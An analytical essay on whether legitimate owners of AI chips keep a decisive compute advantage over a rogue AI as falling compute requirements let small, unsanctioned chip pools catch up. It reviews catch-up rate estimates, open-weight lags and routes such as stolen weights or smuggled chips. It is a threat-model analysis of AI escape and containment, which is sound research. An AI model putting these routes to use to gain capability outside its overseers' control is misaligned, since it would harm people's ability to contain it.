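# Falling compute requirements and the compute advantage over rogue AI

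## Why the share of compute matters against rogue AI

Modern AI systems depend on compute (computing power), the arithmetic that specialised chips perform when a developer builds a model and when anyone uses it. Companies and governments that answer to the law own or rent nearly all of those chips. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and is not under their control. It would be limited to unsanctioned compute, meaning hardware that it or its human helpers could use without the knowledge or consent of the people responsible for that hardware. Some people who worry about rogue AI find this imbalance reassuring, but developers need less compute every year to reach the same capability, so a small pool of chips can do more each year.

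### What compute buys

An AI model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, liken compute to an engine and data to its fuel; the algorithms determine which operations the engine performs. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but not chips, so arguments about who can build what often depend on how many chips each party has.

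Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 of them a second on 16-bit numbers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock of hardware into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Using 16-bit rates would usually give a similar result, since halving the bits in each number tends to double a chip's speed. Both rates are specifications on paper, and performance on real workloads differs from them.

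To train a model, chips process an enormous quantity of data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One H100 at full speed would take about 16,000 years to do that much computation, while a hundred thousand of them at 40 per cent of full speed would take a little under five months.

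More compute lets a developer use more parameters and more data, and Sastry and colleagues note that general performance improves predictably as compute grows. Developers also use compute to find out which methods work. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments, and the rest for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer with more chips therefore has an advantage in discovering better methods as well as in applying them.

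An organisation with enough chips to train a frontier model, one at the highest capability that any model has reached so far, can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. Running a finished model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. A common rule of thumb is that training a model with N parameters on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6ND operations, while running it takes about 2N operations for each token it processes. The compute that trained the model could therefore produce about 3D tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion, enough for some 12,000 copies to write ten million tokens a day each for a year. This estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, partly because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, but the number of copies would still be very large.

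### The reassuring argument

Imagine that a rogue AI has got hold of some chips and begun to do harm. It has advantages over the people trying to stop it. It can break laws, and it needs nobody's approval before it acts. Its opponents have committees, lawyers, customers and voters, and they will often be slow. The case for expecting them to prevail anyway goes like this:

1. Compute buys better models and more copies of them.
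2. Legitimate compute holders, the companies, governments and institutions that own or rent AI chips openly and answer to the law, have nearly all of the world's AI chips.
3. They can therefore field more capable models than the rogue AI can, in far larger numbers, and put them to work on finding it, securing the systems it would attack and repairing the damage.
4. That margin is wide enough to make up for slowness and rules.

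The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a large compute advantage to safety. It requires something close to what writers on AI safety call the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that whoever holds most of the resources can use them as effectively as a smaller rival uses its own. This may not hold, because attack may take fewer resources than defence. The claim about who has the chips is easier to check, because people have counted them.

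### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to start operating after they are sold, or 12 million if they take six. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total that Epoch AI could trace, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone owned around a quarter.

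OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, while Google and Meta devote much of their hardware to cloud customers or to recommending posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier laboratory and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), ranging from about 615,000 at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. That total is under two-fifths of the 16 million that were probably running, so most of the compute on the legitimate side was not being used for frontier AI. Its owners could move it to defence in an emergency, but the reassuring argument holds for the whole stock only if they do.

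The largest single site that Epoch AI tracks is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with just over a million. In September 2024, the largest site had 100,000. By Epoch AI's figures, the size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Meta plans a site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents for January 2028.

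The total stock of compute is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The compute used to train individual frontier models has grown faster, at about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

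A rogue AI could not easily get around this by making its own chips. TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. So any unsanctioned pool of chips has to come from the existing stock or from ordinary sales.

However, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China, with a median of 660,000, despite US restrictions on exports of advanced chips. These chips went to states and companies evading a trade rule, and nobody suggests that a rogue AI has them, but the smuggling is evidence against assuming that officials would notice any large diversion. No one outside the industry has a complete record of where the chips are, either. The sites listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered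 an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute in September 2026.

A small share of the world's compute can still be a large amount. The smuggling figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents is roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI, but more than six times the capacity of the largest AI data centre in September 2024.

### The objection

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling because of algorithmic progress, which covers any improvement in methods or data that reduces this requirement. Sastry and colleagues list such progress among the limits of any policy that works by controlling chips. It raises the objection that, if the requirement falls several-fold a year, a small share of compute that is inadequate today will soon do what now takes a giant data centre.

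The arithmetic is short. Let R be the training compute that today's frontier model requires, U the compute that a small pool could supply over the same number of months, and c the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If the pool never grows, it reaches today's frontier after

t = ln(R/U) / ln(c) years.

A pool with a hundredth of Colossus 2's compute, say 15,000 H100-equivalents against 1.5 million, would wait 4.2 years if c is 3 and two years if c is 10. A pool ten times smaller again would wait 6.3 years or three. For a given c, each tenfold reduction in the pool adds the same delay. The objection is strong because, when the requirement falls exponentially, even a hundredfold advantage delays the smaller pool by only a few years. Estimates of c differ a good deal, and the length of the delay depends heavily on which of them is right.

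### A fixed level and a moving frontier

The objection is sound as a claim about when unsanctioned compute will reach a fixed level of capability, that of today's frontier. It does not establish that unsanctioned compute will gain on the frontier as it advances, because legitimate compute holders also have better methods and keep adding chips.

Effective compute is a useful notion here. It means physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. Suppose the legitimate side has physical compute L, the rogue side has U, and both use methods that multiply the value of their chips by A. Then the ratio of their effective compute is

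(L × A) / (U × A) = L / U,

and A has dropped out. Methods could improve tenfold in a year and the ratio would stay where it was. It changes when one side adds chips faster than the other, or when the two sides do not have the same methods. They may well not: laboratories keep some discoveries secret and some techniques pay off only in very large training runs, while a weaker developer can save effort by training on the outputs of a stronger model.

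If the compute requirement falls fourfold a year, the pool of 15,000 H100-equivalents will be able to train a model that matches today's frontier in about 3.3 years. If the compute in frontier training runs grows by 2.5 times a year over that period, only half the recent pace, the frontier model will then use about 20 times as much physical compute as today's. The pool would be some 2,000 times behind the frontier in physical compute, up from 100 times at the start, even though it could now match the earlier frontier model.

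The type of danger determines whether a rogue AI's absolute capability or its capability relative to the defenders matters more. Some capabilities may be catastrophic in anyone's hands, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a deadly pathogen. For these, the absolute level matters more, and a lead at the frontier helps only if the defenders use the time to prepare. In a continuing contest, where each side hunts for weaknesses in the other's computers, relative capability matters more. The defenders may therefore still have their advantage when a small pool of compute reaches today's frontier, but the small pool could be dangerous even if that advantage is growing.

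### Training a model and running one

All the calculations above concern training, but a rogue AI might never need to train a model, because it could use one that someone else has already paid to train. It could run a copy of itself if it had managed to take its parameters with it. It could also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it.

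In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models at four months. For cyber capabilities, which matter most directly for an AI that needs to break into other people's machines, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. These lags are much shorter than the 4.2 years or the two years in the example above. Unlike those figures, they measure how soon a well-equipped developer releases the weights of a model of a given quality, and they would lengthen if such developers stopped doing so.

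For a rogue AI that starts with a finished model, the size of its compute pool mainly limits how many copies it can run and how fast they work. The legitimate side can still run more copies, and its advantage may be larger than the difference in chip counts. Agentic inference, in which a model carries out long, multi-step tasks on its own, depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw operations. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Gains like this come from the newest chips, so a rogue AI using stolen or ageing hardware would benefit less.

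## How fast the compute needed for training falls

The time a small pool of chips takes to reach today's frontier depends on c, the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. Central estimates of c for language models run from about 3 to about 60. At the high figure, a pool with a hundredth of the compute required today would have enough in little more than a year. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have looked at different years, counted different kinds of improvement, and sometimes used one name for two quantities.

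### What the catch-up rate measures

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the least training compute known to reach a fixed capability falls in a year. If the first developer to reach some level of capability uses 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and a year later another developer reaches the same level with 10^24, the catch-up rate is tenfold per year. The rate is based on the known model that used the least training compute at each date, and a typical developer may need much more.

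Some authors give a halving time instead. If the requirement falls by a factor of c each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln c months.

| Fall per year | Halving time | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 2.0 years |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.1 years |

Progress at the frontier, unlike catch-up, is how much the best models improve through better methods alone. Measuring it strictly would require knowing how the methods of 2020 would have performed with the compute of 2026, and nobody has run that experiment. Measuring catch-up requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

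Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because the second developer to reach a level knows it is achievable and can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. However, if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, a modest improvement in methods there may be worth a very large amount of compute. Catch-up is the relevant measure for estimating when unsanctioned compute could match today's frontier, since a rogue AI could also use whatever help is publicly available.

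Estimates of catch-up depend on what counts as the same capability. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), by the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, points out that they may change with the test and the metric. The choice was easy in early work on image recognition, where researchers tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, on a standard set of pictures. It is harder for language models because they do many different things and few tests of them stay difficult for long.

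### The threefold estimate

The figure that most later writers start from comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They avoided the problem of short-lived tests by using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted the equation

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

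where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The two q terms stand for better methods and grow exponentially with the calendar year. When q_D has doubled, a developer gets from a given dataset what once took twice as much data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so growth in the q terms translates into a fall in the compute needed for a given loss.

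*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the result as a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to three, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. Ho has since recalculated the interval with updated data, which left the central estimate unchanged but widened the interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

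This estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. The data end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. There is therefore good reason to expect the compute needed to fall faster after 2023, even if the estimate is accurate for the years it covers.

Another problem with the historical estimates is that the equation gives every laboratory the same algorithmic quality, q, in the same year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this rules out any company having better algorithms than its competitors, or companies having better ones than universities. The assumption would do little harm if differences in quality were unrelated to how much data each laboratory used, but laboratories choose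 how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

If the laboratories with the best methods also have the largest datasets, β comes out too high, because the fitted equation attributes the effect of their methods to their data. The estimated rate of progress in using data has β in its denominator, so it comes out too low. If the laboratories with better methods use less data, the error is reversed. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. A true rate of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and as 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume.

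Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed suggest that the original estimate is too high. They put β at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper put it at about 0.04. If selection bias explained the whole discrepancy, the rate of progress would be overstated about ninefold, and the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the original authors attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

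Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating, but *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, gives an example that is hard to reconcile with a ninefold correction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. By comparing it with other GPT models, Ho estimates that the compute needed falls two- to fivefold a year. If the halving time were six years, five years of better methods would have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

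### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss is only an indirect guide to what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced it with a general capability score. They linked 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, through the models that had taken several of them, and assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models gives a capability of 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

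The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, had enough data for the main analysis, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6. These numbers are at least consistent with one another. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 of those units. That leaves 0.28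 for better methods, which is close to the 0.297 rise in b.

The same paper contains several other estimates:

| Variant | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from the Llama families, models with the highest b | 9× | 3–40× |
| Distilled models and the Qwen 2.5 family included | 5× | 3–20× between families |
| k from all models together, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
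| k from all models together, models with the highest b | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models of similar capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

Most of the spread comes from k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. If b rises by 0.30 a year, a k of 0.12 implies a twelvefold fall each year, 0.168 a sixfold fall and 0.22 a fourfold fall. The Llama 3.1 family gives 0.12, and the authors do not know why it differs from the two older families. They distrust this estimate but found no strong reason to leave it out.

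Estimating k from all the models together gives 0.22, which is biased upwards because newer models had both more compute and better methods. Fitting one line through old and new models attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, so the estimates of 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold are probably too low. The regression includes release date as a separate variable to correct for this, but date and compute rose together so closely that it cannot reliably separate their effects. Its 20-fold estimate implies a k of about 0.12, close to that of Llama 3.1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this problem to the difficulty economists face when they measure technological progress as the growth that capital and labour do not explain.

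The estimate also depends on the choice of models. The most capable model at a given date is often not the most efficient one, and following the models with the highest b gives ninefold instead of sixfold. Ninefold is therefore closer to a catch-up rate. The last line of the table is a catch-up rate in the strict sense, but the authors have the least confidence in it.

Estimates that use a fixed k assume methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence that they do not, which would make a single catch-up rate misleading for a developer with little compute.

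A related method replaces the capability score with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, estimated how the horizon grows with compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and from this put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. Ho's essay lists this estimate as threefold, with an interval from twofold to 40-fold.

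### Lines through the cheapest models

The 60-fold figure comes from the simplest method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at that time averaged ten benchmarks. The procedure was:

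1. Choose a threshold on the index, such as 20 points, and find the first model to reach it.
2. Moving forward in time, keep each model that reaches the threshold with less training compute than any before it.
3. Plot the logarithm of those models' compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope is the catch-up rate at that threshold.
4. Repeat for the other thresholds, from 5 to 60 points in steps of five.

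Twelve thresholds had enough models to fit a line. On these lines, the compute needed for training fell by between 2.1-fold and about 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of the logarithms, which was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57-fold. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to thresholds of 50 and above, where each line ran through only two models.

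The weighted mean depends heavily on the 45-point threshold, where six models released over less than seven months give the 30,000-fold slope. Without that threshold, and with the other weights unchanged, the mean falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median is the better summary of these data. Taking other research into account, Scher estimates overall that catch-up runs at about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

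Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Scher added 10 per cent for post-training, for a total of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token, and Scher calculates that training it took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh as much as the older model. Alibaba released it seven and a half months after the older model, and it performs better when in its reasoning mode.

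An elevenfold fall should take 7.1 months at 57-fold a year, a little over ten months at 16-fold and more than two years at threefold. This pair alone implies about 46-fold a year. Both models come from Alibaba, so the comparison does not mix an efficient laboratory with a wasteful one. Reasoning does not explain the whole saving, because the base models, before post-training, are also close in capability. But this is only one pair, and Scher picked two models that were near the frontier of efficiency when they came out.

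### Objections to the fast estimates

A commenter on Scher's post argued that the result depended mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers, the commenter said, had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of similar capability would seem to need far less. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the drop in the mean was large, given that it was probably due to Grok 3 alone.

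Missing data may also distort the trend at Grok 3's level. Most commercial developers do not disclose their training compute, so the analysis omits many of their models. OpenAI's o1 plausibly reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the line at that level should start lower and fall less steeply.

Errors at the low end of compute are more troublesome because the method keeps only the models trained with the least compute. An estimate that is far too low can set the trend, while one that is too high usually drops out of the analysis. An early version showed compute requirements falling about 200-fold a year because the entries for two small models were wrong. Scher corrected those, but smaller errors of the same kind will tend to make the fall look faster than it was.

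Estimates based on models released close together can also be misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues note that extrapolating from those two models would give a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year. The gap arose because OpenAI trained its model more efficiently than xAI did. Whitfill objected that the 2024 equation ignores such differences between laboratories. Fitting a line through the models that needed the least compute for a given performance doesn't use that equation, but it can also make those differences look like progress.

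Developers may also tune their models to the tests. They have had more opportunity to do this with later models, and test questions leak into training data over time. The Artificial Analysis index included tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Scher replies that people care about the cost of doing today's tasks, and that a model's score on them is informative even if the comparison is unfair to older models. That is reasonable for someone planning a purchase, but it is a weaker defence of an estimate meant to hold capability fixed.

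Ho and colleagues tested directly for tuning by comparing recent benchmarks on which a major laboratory had publicly reported a score with those on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier and could easily have arisen by chance. The test does not rule out tuning that affects both groups, but it provides no evidence that most of the measured progress is an artefact.

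Most of the training compute estimates in these data count only pre-training, so they understate the total for a recent model if its developer used a lot of compute to teach it to reason. Scher believes that post-training added less than 10 per cent for the vast majority of the models, with Grok 4 among the exceptions, but too little information is public for anyone to confirm this. The 2024 estimate excludes the gains from post-training as well as the compute it used, so it is probably too low.

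Reasoning models also complicate these estimates because they trade training compute for inference compute. A model that writes out many intermediate steps can match a larger model that answers at once, so its training looks efficient even though each answer takes more compute. Ho's essay cites an earlier estimate that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests, but a gain from one new technique may not recur every year.

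Scher does not think this matters much for catastrophic risk, because a single harmful task costs little compared with many bad actors' budgets. One study put the cost of a successful software exploit at about $24. The commenter answered that models are still far from doing the most dangerous tasks, and that running costs do matter for the hardest useful tasks they can do. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests. At two operations per active parameter per token, it still performed fewer operations in total because it has so few active parameters, but by Scher's price estimates it was about ten times as expensive to run.

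### A best guess of tenfold

In a February 2026 essay, Ho reviews these studies and guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. The guess covers all training compute, including post-training. Ho did not derive it from a formula, and warns that it might be different on another day. The evidence for it is that several imperfect methods all give a fall of at least several-fold a year, and comparisons of individual models support this.

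The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share data and some authors. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months from three sources. The first is Epoch AI's figure for pre-training. The second is based on a guess of about fourfold improvement a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third comes from the prices of open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. These sources measure or estimate different quantities, so their figures could easily have been far apart without any of them being wrong.

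*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range from threefold to 60-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses tenfold a year for the growth of effective compute, which it gets by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, then rounding down. This is easy to confuse with Ho's tenfold, which covers only better methods and data. If Ho's figure replaced the 3 for algorithms, effective compute would grow almost 40-fold a year.

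A sensible working figure for the catch-up rate since 2023 is about tenfold, though fivefold and 20-fold are both plausible. Threefold looks too low because it leaves out post-training and much of the help that later developers get from earlier models, and 60-fold looks too high because it depends so much on one steep line.

### A forecast that has come due

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who had criticised the method predicted 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

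The date has passed, but no resolution seems to have been published. The index no longer allows a simple one because Artificial Analysis has rescaled it, so a score of 65 in late 2026 is not equivalent to a 65 in 2025. One could instead look for the newer model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current version with the least training compute. However, different tests might rank the two models differently, and the comparison would still require reliable compute estimates for small, efficient models, which are the hardest to get.

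Even an unambiguous resolution would have settled little. If the requirement had fallen threefold a year, it would have reached about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is inside Scher's interval and just outside the commenter's. If it had fallen 60-fold a year, it would have reached about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is inside both.

We learn more about the dispute from the predictions than we would have from their resolution. They imply falls of 20-fold and about 13-fold over the year, so the proponent and the critic expected similar results. The critic thought this measure would overstate true catch-up, partly because of tuning and the use of more inference compute, but agreed that threefold is too low.

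### Evidence from late 2026

Newer estimates of the catch-up rate are scarce. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, showed no new estimate after Ho's essay. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, relies on older estimates of 2.7-fold a year for language models, 2.5-fold for image recognition and 3.2-fold from the prices of open-weight models. The language-model data end in 2023, so that estimate doesn't cover 2026.

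In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

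This acceleration casts doubt on whether estimates from 2023 to 2025 still apply, although it is not itself a catch-up rate. In the equation C = k × ln F + b, any acceleration that does not come from compute must come from b, which represents better methods. If total progress rises from 0.55 to 1.05 units a year while compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the contribution of better methods rises from 0.28 to 0.78 units, and the implied annual fall in the compute requirement goes from around fivefold to around a hundredfold. The calculation combines two different indexes and applies one company's acceleration to an industry-wide trend, so the hundredfold figure is too unreliable to use as an estimate. But the calculation shows how quickly the rate could change if AI is speeding up AI research.

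Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's acceleration in detail. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that disclosing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others a road map. While the methods stay secret, they can make Anthropic's models improve faster without lowering the compute others need.

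## Where the savings come from and who can use them

The tenfold yearly saving is a guess at what the most efficient developers achieve from all methods combined, and a developer with few chips may not get all of it. Ho, who made the guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds the total suspiciously large. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at tenfold a year it should have used compute about a million times more efficiently, yet the two designs do not look very different. Ho suggests that much of the saving came from better training data, and that a few design changes save more compute the larger the training run. Better data should help a small developer at least as much as a large one, but those design changes would help it less.

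### Designs that need a large run

The best evidence for scale-dependent gains, which grow with the size of the training run, comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small models of two designs: the LSTM, a leading design for language models until 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it and underlies nearly all of today's models. In both, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as a power of compute. If it shrinks as C^(−a) for the LSTM and C^(−b) for the Transformer, then an LSTM that matches a Transformer trained with C operations needs

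k × C^(b/a − 1)

times as much compute, where k is a constant. With equal exponents, the Transformer would save the same proportion at every scale. The MIT group measured 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the saving grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in C. A run a hundredth the size gets about a sixth of the saving.

Ho, working from an earlier version of the paper, gives a compute saving of 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The current version gives 7.9-fold and 29-fold at about the same sizes. These are tiny runs. An H100 at full speed would finish the smaller in one second and the larger in half a minute.

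Most of the other changes the group tested, such as newer ways of normalising a model's internal signals or encoding word order, each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they saved about as much in small runs as in larger ones. Their savings also overlapped, so testing them together with the switch to the Transformer saved only about a third of what multiplying the separate savings would suggest.

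The other scale-dependent gain came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that developers should spend more of their compute on data and less on parameters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change cut compute requirements 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023's models. It made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026).

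A developer limited to small runs would have missed most of the measured progress. Using projections from the earlier version of the MIT paper, Forethought estimates that developers whose training runs grew with the frontier became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, while those who stayed at 10^18 FLOP became 155 times as efficient. Nearly all of the smaller gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

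The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is over, and even the smallest developer now starts with a Transformer, so the historical rate of algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs but doesn't improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because the calculation assumes that mixture-of-experts halves the compute needed at every size. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts algorithmic progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

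Today's frontier models came from very large training runs, so a new scale-dependent method might greatly reduce the compute needed to match them. But matching them would then take a smaller run, and the next such method would save less on it. If most future gains are scale-dependent, the compute needed for a fixed capability should fall more slowly as it approaches what a small pool can supply.

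That condition is far from certain, because the measurements stop far below the scales that matter. The saving of more than 20,000-fold that Ho quotes is an extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP from LSTM runs below 10^17. In the current version of the paper, the extrapolation goes to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about the size of notable runs in 2023, and gives a saving of 3,360-fold. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the saving would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold. The final experiments took three days on eight ageing V100 chips. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs for large runs, so better settings might narrow the gap, and nobody is likely to pay to train an LSTM large enough to test this.

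The Transformer almost certainly scales better than the LSTM, since an earlier study of speech models found the same thing, but the 20,000 figure is less certain. Epoch AI's essay adds that capabilities improved in the year before its publication without much growth in training compute, an improvement that scale-dependent methods would not explain.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, drew a similar distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations. They estimated from the original papers that the Transformer saved 20- to 50-fold and mixture-of-experts 7- to 11-fold, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent changes they reviewed each saved less than twofold. They then tested several changes on two sizes of a GPT-2-style model. In the table, a number above 1 means the change saved compute.

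| Change | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
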